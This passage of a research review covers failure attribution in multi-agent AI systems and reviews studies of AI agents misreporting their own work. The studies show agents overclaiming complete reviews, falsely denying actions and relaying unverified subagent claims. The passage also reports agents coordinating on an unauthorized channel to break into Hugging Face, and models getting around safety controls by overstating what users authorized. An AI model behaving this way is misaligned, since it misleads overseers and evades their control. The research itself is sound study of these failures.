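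The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

Developers often give an AI judge a reference answer to check against, which should prevent mistakes about who did what if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges use the reference. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen models to grade strictly by the reference. In one example, they changed the reference to "Lando Norris", and the judge marked an answer naming Lando Norris as incorrect.

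The table shows accuracy on science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched a judge's existing knowledge. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but many relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

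Lee and colleagues replaced one name or fact with another; they did not swap two parties in an event. A model also has no prior knowledge of a company's private accident, though it may still have strong expectations about who did what. If, according to the reference, the Worker overruled the Reviewer, an older judge might reject a correct answer because Reviewers normally do the overruling. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models are much less prone to this error. Graders that believe an AI agent's false report of its own work are a different problem, because the answer they are grading misleads them.

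### Scores that leave out the alternative

A reward model could identify every offender and victim and still misjudge harm. Richens and colleagues prove that for any fixed score that depends only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, some change in how acts lead to outcomes makes the highest-scoring policy needlessly harmful. This is true even if the model that pursues the score is retrained under the new conditions. The proof assumes only that the person cares to some extent about outcomes, not just about which act the model chooses.

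In the example of the two treatments, people could teach a reward model to penalize a death after Treatment 2 more heavily than a death after Treatment 1, since only Treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived. But if a new strain of the disease reversed this, so that only Treatment 1 killed such patients, the old penalties would favour the wrong treatment. To adapt, the score has to account for what would have happened without the treatment.

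The theorem guarantees that such a change exists, not that it is likely, and developers can collect new labels when conditions change. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the harm from the utility instead:

V = U − λ × harm

where a larger λ means a stronger aversion to harm. They tried this on a statistical model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a slightly lower one gave up 2% of the benefit and removed 90% of the expected harm. The method requires a causal model of the situation, which is much easier to get for a drug trial than for a quarrel between a landlord and a tenant.

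### A role-swap test for reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the style of answers, Wu reversed labels, and Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers. A direct test would swap who did what to whom and keep everything else the same.

It could start with two records of the deletion. In Record 1, the Planner tells the Worker which table to delete, and in Record 2 the Worker tells the Planner. The reward model scores the same two answers, "The Planner chose the table" and "The Worker chose the table", against each record. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the correct answer's lead over the wrong one for Record 1 and Record 2. Then:

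role signal = (*g*₁ + *g*₂) / 2

bias towards naming the Planner = (*g*₁ − *g*₂) / 2

The reward model gets both records right only if its role signal is larger than the absolute value of its bias. Suppose *g*₁ is 1.5 and *g*₂ is −0.9. The role signal is then 0.3 and the bias is 1.2, so the reward model gets Record 1 right and Record 2 wrong. Guessing would give the same accuracy on average, but this reward model does respond to the swap, though its bias toward blaming a Planner outweighs that response. If the role signal were zero, a researcher could train a probe on the reward model's hidden states to find out whether it lacks the role information or has it but doesn't use it.

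The test should include passive versions of each answer, such as "The table was chosen by the Planner", to check that the scores depend on the event rather than the word order. Some wrong answers should be longer and better organized, to measure how much polish outweighs a false accusation in the score. The test should also include cases of self-defence and quoted threats, where a wrong answer identifies the victim as the offender. Several careful readers should label every pair while consulting the record. If the reward model does badly, developers can add similar pairs to its training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for style, and keep some kinds of event out of training to see whether it has learned about roles or only about Planners and Workers.

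## Finding the responsible agent in a transcript

An investigator can read the transcript of the deleted table incident in a few minutes. Other transcripts run to more than a hundred steps, many containing small mistakes that didn't affect the outcome, so developers would like a model to read them instead. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the AI agent and the step responsible for a failure.

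The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through a team until later failures make it hard to see where it began. The Planner's false claim that the table held test data may turn up again in the Worker's notes, the Reviewer's approval and the final report to the user. A search for the claim would then find it in four places, only the first of which is its origin.

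### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the task into something measurable. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The correction replaces one action, leaves everything before it alone and lets the later steps adjust. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* of the run τ is decisive if

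*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ with that action corrected) = 0

When a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

This is close to the but-for test, but it considers only mistakes and has a rule for choosing among them. In the deleted-table case, it selects only the Planner. Correcting the Reviewer's approval would also have saved the orders, but that mistake came later, so it doesn't count. The formal definitions, by contrast, gave the Planner, the Reviewer and the Worker full responsibility.

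Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to 184 failures from 127 systems and called the collection Who&When. Software had assembled 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team with agents for browsing the web and reading files. Three experts read the logs and labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on the work and was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before the three discussed the doubtful cases.

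### Three ways to read a log

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the culprit in three ways. It could read the whole log at once. It could read one step at a time and stop at the first step it considered a mistake. Or it could decide which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. These are the averages across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

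| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two accuracy figures that people usually quote, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step at fault, come from different methods. The method that read the whole log at once identified the step less often than a random choice would have.

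The step-by-step method is inherently weak on long logs because each additional step gives the judge another chance to object wrongly. If a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 66% chance of reaching step 9 (0.95⁸) but only a 23% chance of reaching step 30 (0.95²⁹). On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

Combining two methods helped a little. The judge first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. On the Magentic-One logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as much text as reading the whole log once.

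The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. That helps a developer decide what to improve first, but it doesn't establish that the browsing agent caused any particular failure.

### Newer models and fuller records

Those results are out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on logs from the same collection. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time and the right step 35.7% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's earlier scores of about 55% and at most 9%. On the shorter logs from automatically assembled teams, Opus 5 scored 66.7% for agents and 50.8% for steps. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 logs,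 so they can't settle which of the new models is best, but the improvement on GPT-4o is large.

Part of the remaining difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably for this reason. In the deleted-table example, such a log would contain the Worker's command but not the full instructions and context the Worker received. If the Planner's instruction were missing, the Worker would appear to have chosen the table on its own, and even a careful reader could not correct that error from the log.

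Chen and colleagues built a collection of 220 failures, TraceElephant, that includes each agent's inputs, its tool results and the design of the system. They tested a judge that could look things up in this record as it went along:

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, and could rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

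The third option let the judge restart the system from a suspicious step and check whether changing that step altered the outcome. This option follows the definition of a decisive error most literally, but it added only three points. In all of these results, the judge was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the scores for the judge with the full record fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

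### Rebuilding the links between steps

A log lists steps chronologically, but a step may depend on something that happened much earlier. Several newer methods try to recover these dependencies. The basic procedure is to link each step to the earlier steps whose output it used, then follow those links back from the failure. At each step, the judge checks whether the agent acted wrongly given what it had been told.

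In the example, the loss traces back to the Worker's command, then to the Planner's instruction and finally to the user's request. The request was reasonable, so the Planner's choice of table is the earliest wrong step on the path. A backup report arrived in between, but nobody used it, so it isn't on the path and the judge can ignore it.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use such links. The model represents the steps as one network and the agents as another, with arrows that follow the order of events. It processes the arrows into a step separately from the arrows out of it, because earlier events help to show whether the step was reasonable, while later events show its effects. A model that mixed the two could mistake a consequence for a cause. ASCon also combines each agent's steps into a profile and uses it to reassess the individual steps, so it can consider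 whether an action suited that agent's job.

On a test with one root fault per run, ASCon found the responsible agent 81.0% of the time and the faulty step 63.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given only a prompt, scored 54.3% and 32.7%. But ASCon's arrows join only consecutive steps and the agents that took them, so the network represents the order of steps better than it represents which steps depended on which. For example, if the Reviewer relied on a message from twenty steps earlier, no arrow connects the two steps directly.

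A much simpler method has since outperformed it on several tests. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by its words and word fragments. It compares pairs of steps from the same log to learn which features mark the step that annotators labeled as the error. It then scores every step and picks the highest. RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of cases on the Who&When Pro collection, but in only 27.1% on TraceElephant, where ASCon scored 18.8%.

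### Errors that researchers planted

Those two collections differ mainly in where their errors came from. TraceElephant contains failures that occurred naturally, while Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs according to *CatchBench* (2026), contains errors that researchers inserted on purpose. The advantage of inserting errors is that the researchers know where each one is and don't need experts to argue about the label.

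But planting an error can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro's runs of one agent, which plays text games. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step that contained any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, without understanding the game.

One of Duan and colleagues' own experiments also supports this. They hid the content words in Who&When Pro and withheld the task, and their program still found the exact step 86.8% of the time. It did this without access to what the agents were discussing, so it can't be relying much on who misled whom. Its 27.1% accuracy on natural failures is a better guide to how it would perform on an accident file, although it also had far fewer logs to learn from there (218 in total, against 6,257).

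The same caution applies to a result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained probes on seven small models and found that the probes usually located the failing step more accurately than the models' answers did. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The researchers conclude that the models represent the answer internally but don't output it.

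However, the probes had the advantage of training on labeled logs from the same collection, so they may have learned what a labeled step usually looks like, as RecordRoute can from words alone. Zheng and colleagues also found attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step. They fed those heads' selection into the part of the model that writes the answer, which raised the Qwen model's score to 30.2%. The model can therefore use the information when it is supplied this way, though the researchers needed labels to find the right heads.

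### Whether a failure has one culprit

Chen and colleagues use a different rule from Who&When. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the failure becomes decisive only when that agent fails to catch it, because the run can still recover until then. In their example, one agent invents a fact and two steps later a verifier fails to notice it, so they hold the verifier responsible.

For the deleted table, that rule identifies the Reviewer, the last safeguard that failed, while the Who&When rule identifies the Planner, where the trouble began. Both rules are reasonable, and a developer would probably want to fix both failures. But a judge that understood every step perfectly could still be marked wrong under one of them.

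Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop forcing these disagreements into a single answer. For the paper, three experts independently read 289 logs and flagged every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. When one expert flagged a step, any given other expert had also flagged it slightly less than half the time. Some of the disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might think an agent should have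 searched the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

In and colleagues then asked each model for several answers and ranked the steps by how often they appeared in those answers. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit when the steps that most experts had flagged were near the top. On the long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining three models from different families raised the best score to 0.50.

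They conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models by allowing only one correct answer. This is partly convincing, because a judge that names the Reviewer when the label is "Planner" hasn't necessarily misread the transcript. But the new score gives credit for a rough match, so it can't show that models find the exact step. The experts could also flag as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may only mean that some were stricter than others.

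For the deleted table, an investigator could instead ask the judge to list every mistake whose correction would have saved the orders, and to cite the line of the log that shows each one. The list should then include both the Planner and the Reviewer, and a person can decide how much blame each agent deserves.

### Judging one's own work

Developers often ask an AI agent to judge its own work rather than someone else's, for instance to decide whether the code it has just written is safe to use. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested 10 models and found that they tend to show this bias, meaning they rate an action as safer or more correct because it appears to be their own.

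In one experiment, models wrote patches, which are small changes to a program, and rated how likely each one was to be correct. Automatic tests had established which patches really worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half:

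AUROC = P(good rated above bad) + ½ P(equal ratings)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as part of the user's message | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

At 0.99, the model ranks about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order, and at 0.89 it misranks about 11. The model mostly raised its ratings of the bad patches, the ones a reviewer is meant to stop. In a separate test on insecure code, one arrangement made a model five times as likely to approve a patch. In another test, involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

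Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers presented insecure patches in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Placing the action in the model's own part of the conversation did affect the ratings.

The bias in this experiment appeared only when the model had really written the patch and the patch was in a place that marked it as the model's own. When a model rated another model's patches in the same two positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking system on prepared examples could therefore miss the bias. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce it.

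The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. In the deleted-table example, using a separate Reviewer would therefore be better than asking the Worker to approve its own command, even if both run on the same model. The bias also probably had little effect on the Who&When results, because GPT-4o judged many teams built from GPT-4o but read their logs as outside material. The experiments used short tasks and older models, so the size of the effect in a long session with a current model is uncertain.

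### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Some failures have no mistaken step for a judge to find. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team.

One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the builder had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. At $4,000 each, that would cost an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

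The researchers used five Claude models to compare a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order partly reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Evidently, a model's behavior alone or in one kind of team is a poor guide to its behavior in another kind of team.

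To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Programmers who noticed a problem outside their own part sometimes ignored it, explained it away, or left it to someone else.

On the sepsis task, working alone added an average of 24.1 points across the models. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced that gap to 3.9 points, so the three behaviors accounted for 84% of it. This is strong evidence for that task, but the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its labels. It did have to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

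Failure attribution works poorly in such cases. Suppose every programmer completes its own part as instructed and nobody tests the whole. A decisive error, by definition, requires a wrong action to replace, but each action was right for its purpose. Almost any of the nine agents could have run the missing test, just as any of Halpern's 100 doctors could have treated the patient. The best candidate for blame may be the project manager, which divided up the work and assigned nobody to check the result.

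Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer with the duty to check the whole system and the authority to change any part of it. Besides making the program safer, this would help an investigator, because the safety lead would be responsible if nobody tested the program.

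### Dividing up a crowd

An inquiry in August 2026 dealt with far more than nine agents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the inquiry with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

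The investigators did not look for a single decisive step. They sorted the agents by what their transcripts showed. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous guide to the case, gives these counts:

| What the records show | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents in the data | 1,206 |
| Transcripts with evidence of taking part in the attack | roughly 700 |
| Transcripts in which the agent asked itself whether to join in this or other cheating | at least 20 |
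| Quotations in which an agent considered warning people | 3 |
| Agents known to have tried to warn anyone | 0 |

The groups can overlap, since an agent might hesitate and then join in. A transcript without evidence of participation also doesn't prove that the agent stayed out. Still, the division separates behaviors that a shorter account can easily merge. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized channel. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents found a way to communicate. That figure is the number of attackers, and it undercounts the agents that communicated by about 500.

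Sorting agents by what they did also means that an agent's part doesn't shrink when more agents are involved. Its degree of responsibility, by contrast, would fall to 1/700 if any one of the 700 agents could have done the damage alone.

The last row of the table may show diffusion of responsibility on a large scale, since over a thousand agents were in a position to raise the alarm and none is known to have tried. However, a single agent that came across the attack might not have warned anyone either. Srinivasan and colleagues could compare their teams with the same model working alone, but there is no similar comparison here.

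## What AI agents report about their own actions

METR's investigators could read what the agents had done, but someone who hands a job to an AI agent usually reads only its final message, and the next agent to take over the work may do the same. In the deleted-table accident, the Planner wrote in that message that the old test records were gone.

The message was false, but the Planner may have believed it. As long as the Planner thought the table held test data, nothing in its own transcript contradicted what it told the user. To separate misreporting from honest mistakes about the world, researchers mostly compare an agent's report with its transcript. By that standard, a self-report can go wrong in four ways:

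| Fault | What the Planner might write | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The clean-up is finished." | a warning that someone had changed the table that morning |
| Overclaim | "I checked the table before the deletion." | no attempt to look inside the table |
| False denial | "We didn't touch the live database." | a delete command on the live database |
| Wrong party | "I deleted the table you named." | the Planner's choice of table and the Worker's command |

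In the last row's sentence, the Planner takes credit for a subagent's work and presents its own choice as the user's order. The second error matters more for blame because it makes the user seem responsible for the choice of table. Claude Code made the same error when it told Gareth Dwyer that he had asked it to publish his draft.

Only the wrong-party fault is always a mistake about who did what. For example, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is reporting an action that didn't happen, rather than attributing a real action to the wrong agent or file.

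### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test of overclaiming. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including vetting 240 mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service with 221 files was ready for release. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. Each model did each job 20 times, except for the three jobs involving code that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, giving 1,140 runs in total.

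A file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line from it that appeared in no other file, even if the line came from a search. This measure is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents had read less than half of the lines.

Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another model compared each final report from these runs with the list of untouched files. It found that 409 reports explicitly claimed a complete review, 213 didn't disclose the gap and 152 admitted it. By this count, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. Failing to disclose the gap counts as misleading here because the prompt had asked about coverage.

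The models went wrong in different ways:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete reviews: gap admitted | Gap left out | Full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually kept quiet about the gap, while Opus 5 never kept quiet and often made the false claim. Grok-4.6 would therefore rank better on a test that counted only false claims, and Opus 5 on one that counted only silence.

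The percentages probably overstate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

The researchers planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that skipped some files missed 42.0% when they left this out of the report and 58.2% when they falsely claimed a complete review.

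The missed defects don't show that overclaiming makes an agent careless, because most of the difference comes from what the agents read. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the errors were hard to spot. But their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest, while a reader who believes a false claim of full coverage has no reason to look again.

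### When subagents do the reading

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agents to use subagents or prohibited it, with 600 runs each way:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
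| Misleading reports in total | 276 | 183 |

Smyth and colleagues emphasize that incomplete reviews became more misleading. However, the total number of misleading reports fell by a third because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The reviews that remained incomplete with subagents may also have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

An agent that delegates also has to report on work it didn't do. If a subagent skips ten files but tells its parent agent that it read them all, the parent may repeat the claim without knowing it is false. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

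The experiment pooled everything that the parent and its subagents read, so the totals can't show whether a subagent misled the parent or the parent misled the user. An investigator would need to compare each subagent's report with that subagent's tool calls, and then the parent's report with what the subagents told it.

### What real sessions contain

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real programming sessions for places where a developer corrected an AI agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent reported its own work inaccurately. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a feature was finished, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

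The 22.58% is a share of the visible problems, not of all reports, and it excludes false claims that nobody noticed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall number of problems per user message fell. The share may therefore have grown because agents improved faster at other things than at reporting, not because their reporting got worse.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 work reports with the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This estimate doesn't depend on complaints.

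Of 339 claims in the same study that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, and 8.3% credited real work or information to the wrong source, object or version. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Another changed a list on a settings page but reported making the change in a different part of the program, where the user wanted it.

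These cases resemble binding errors, since the agent attaches a true fact to the wrong thing, but they concern pages and versions rather than parties. Evidence that agents attribute acts to the wrong party still comes mainly from anecdotes like Dwyer's.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, asked how much of an agent's work appears in its report. They studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. Yang, He and colleagues used the same collection, and it makes up part of Tang, Chen and colleagues' data, so the three studies don't independently confirm one another.

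On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model given only the report reconstructed the types of action with an average F1 score of 0.20 out of 1.

The figure of one in eleven shows that a report can't replace the log, but it doesn't show that agents hide things. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even an honest report with four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A developer also has little use for a list of every file the agent opened.

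The study's second question was whether reports drift toward the agent's original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

drift = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|

Here |report| is the number of steps in the report. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order.

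Suppose an agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If it reports only the first two steps, the drift is 0.

The median drift across 2,327 sessions was exactly 0, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But drift increased as agents' actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). The typical report was closer to the log when agents did what they had planned, and closer to the plan when they had mostly abandoned it.

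The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because a very short log matches both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both measures. But controlling for the lengths of all three sequences left 95% of the effect. The drift complicates investigations because accidents often happen when someone departs from the plan, which is also when the report is least likely to follow the log.

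### A judge that believed the reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also wanted to measure how many claims were false. Simple text matching settled about half of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the rest. To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts:

| | Person found support in the log | Person found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model found support | 29 | 37 |
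| Model found none | 7 | 26 |

The model credited 66 of the 99 claims and the human coder 36. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185). The two researchers published this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Their one-in-eleven figure still holds, because a lenient judge can only increase the number of actions that a report seems to cover.

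The claims without support included "All tests pass" from an agent that had only searched through the test files, and "Created PR #117" from one that had only looked at existing work. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program.)

Text matching couldn't settle any of the 99 claims, so the human coder's 36% is a poor estimate for claims in general. The result matters more as a warning about AI judges, because a developer who used this model to grade agents would have rewarded many claims that the logs didn't support.

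### Noticed but not reported

Agents sometimes notice a problem but leave it out of their reports. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models an ordinary data task in a folder that also contained an untrusted program file. A monitor outside the agent's reach recorded whether the file's code ran.

The untrusted code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and the agents mentioned the security issue in only 13 of those trials' final reports. In 46 of the 62, the agents had written something that showed awareness of the risk, so in at least 33 trials the agent recognized the risk but left it out of the report. The user had asked only for some data processing, which may partly explain the omissions, but most people would want to know that untrusted code had run on their computer.

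In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue, the agent denied that the code had run. The monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. The denials were false but not necessarily lies, because the code could run in the background during a routine step. An agent might know the file was dangerous and sincerely believe it had avoided running it.

### Developers' own accounts

Developers now track false reports themselves. Anthropic states in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such overstatement is another example of the wrong-party fault, because the model attributes to the user a permission the user never gave.

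According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to an earlier system card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. A model that summarizes its code honestly may still exaggerate how much it read.

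After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after this change and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. OpenAI also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when GPT-5.6 wrote code.

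### Three explanations

An agent might make a false report because it has lost track of what happened. Long sessions contain many similar steps, and the errors about pages and versions fit this explanation well. The explanation also fits the proof reviews in which some models restated a faulty step in its correct form, then certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. They seem to have recognized a familiar argument and reported the version they expected.

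However, losing track doesn't easily explain why agents err by claiming too much work rather than too little. An agent with a poor memory should sometimes deny work that it did. One part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work was wrong. These numbers are small, but OverclaimBench also gives reason to doubt that agents simply lose track. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, and that much unread material is hard to overlook.

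The second explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, an honest admission may score lower than a false claim, and those scores shape the next version of the model. Smyth and colleagues also suggest a more innocent version. If the training tasks are so easy that models always finish them, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward, so a model may learn only to make the claim.

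OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang, He and colleagues cite another case, in which a model trained to predict the results of tool calls learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. Both examples show that models can learn to claim success because graders reward it, but nobody has yet tested whether this caused the false reports on OverclaimBench.

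The third explanation is ordinary summarising. Every useful report leaves things out, and a writer in a hurry may use the plan as an outline. This probably explains most of the omissions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted, and perhaps some of the drift toward the plan. It doesn't explain why an agent would claim to have read every proof when it hasn't.

All three may be at work in different reports. Some experiments could help to separate them:

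| Experiment | If the agent lost track | If training rewarded appearances | If it was only summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the report, ask which files the agent never opened | wrong answers in both directions | mostly right answers | mostly right answers |
| Before the report, ask it to mention every gap | gaps still missing | some false claims remain | gaps appear |
| Train a copy with a grader that sees only reports | no particular change | more false claims | no particular change |

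All of these methods have limits. Asking about unopened files prompts the agent to check its transcript, so a correct answer shows only that the information was available. It does not show that the agent consulted it when writing the report. An agent trained to look successful may also give a misleading answer to the follow-up question.

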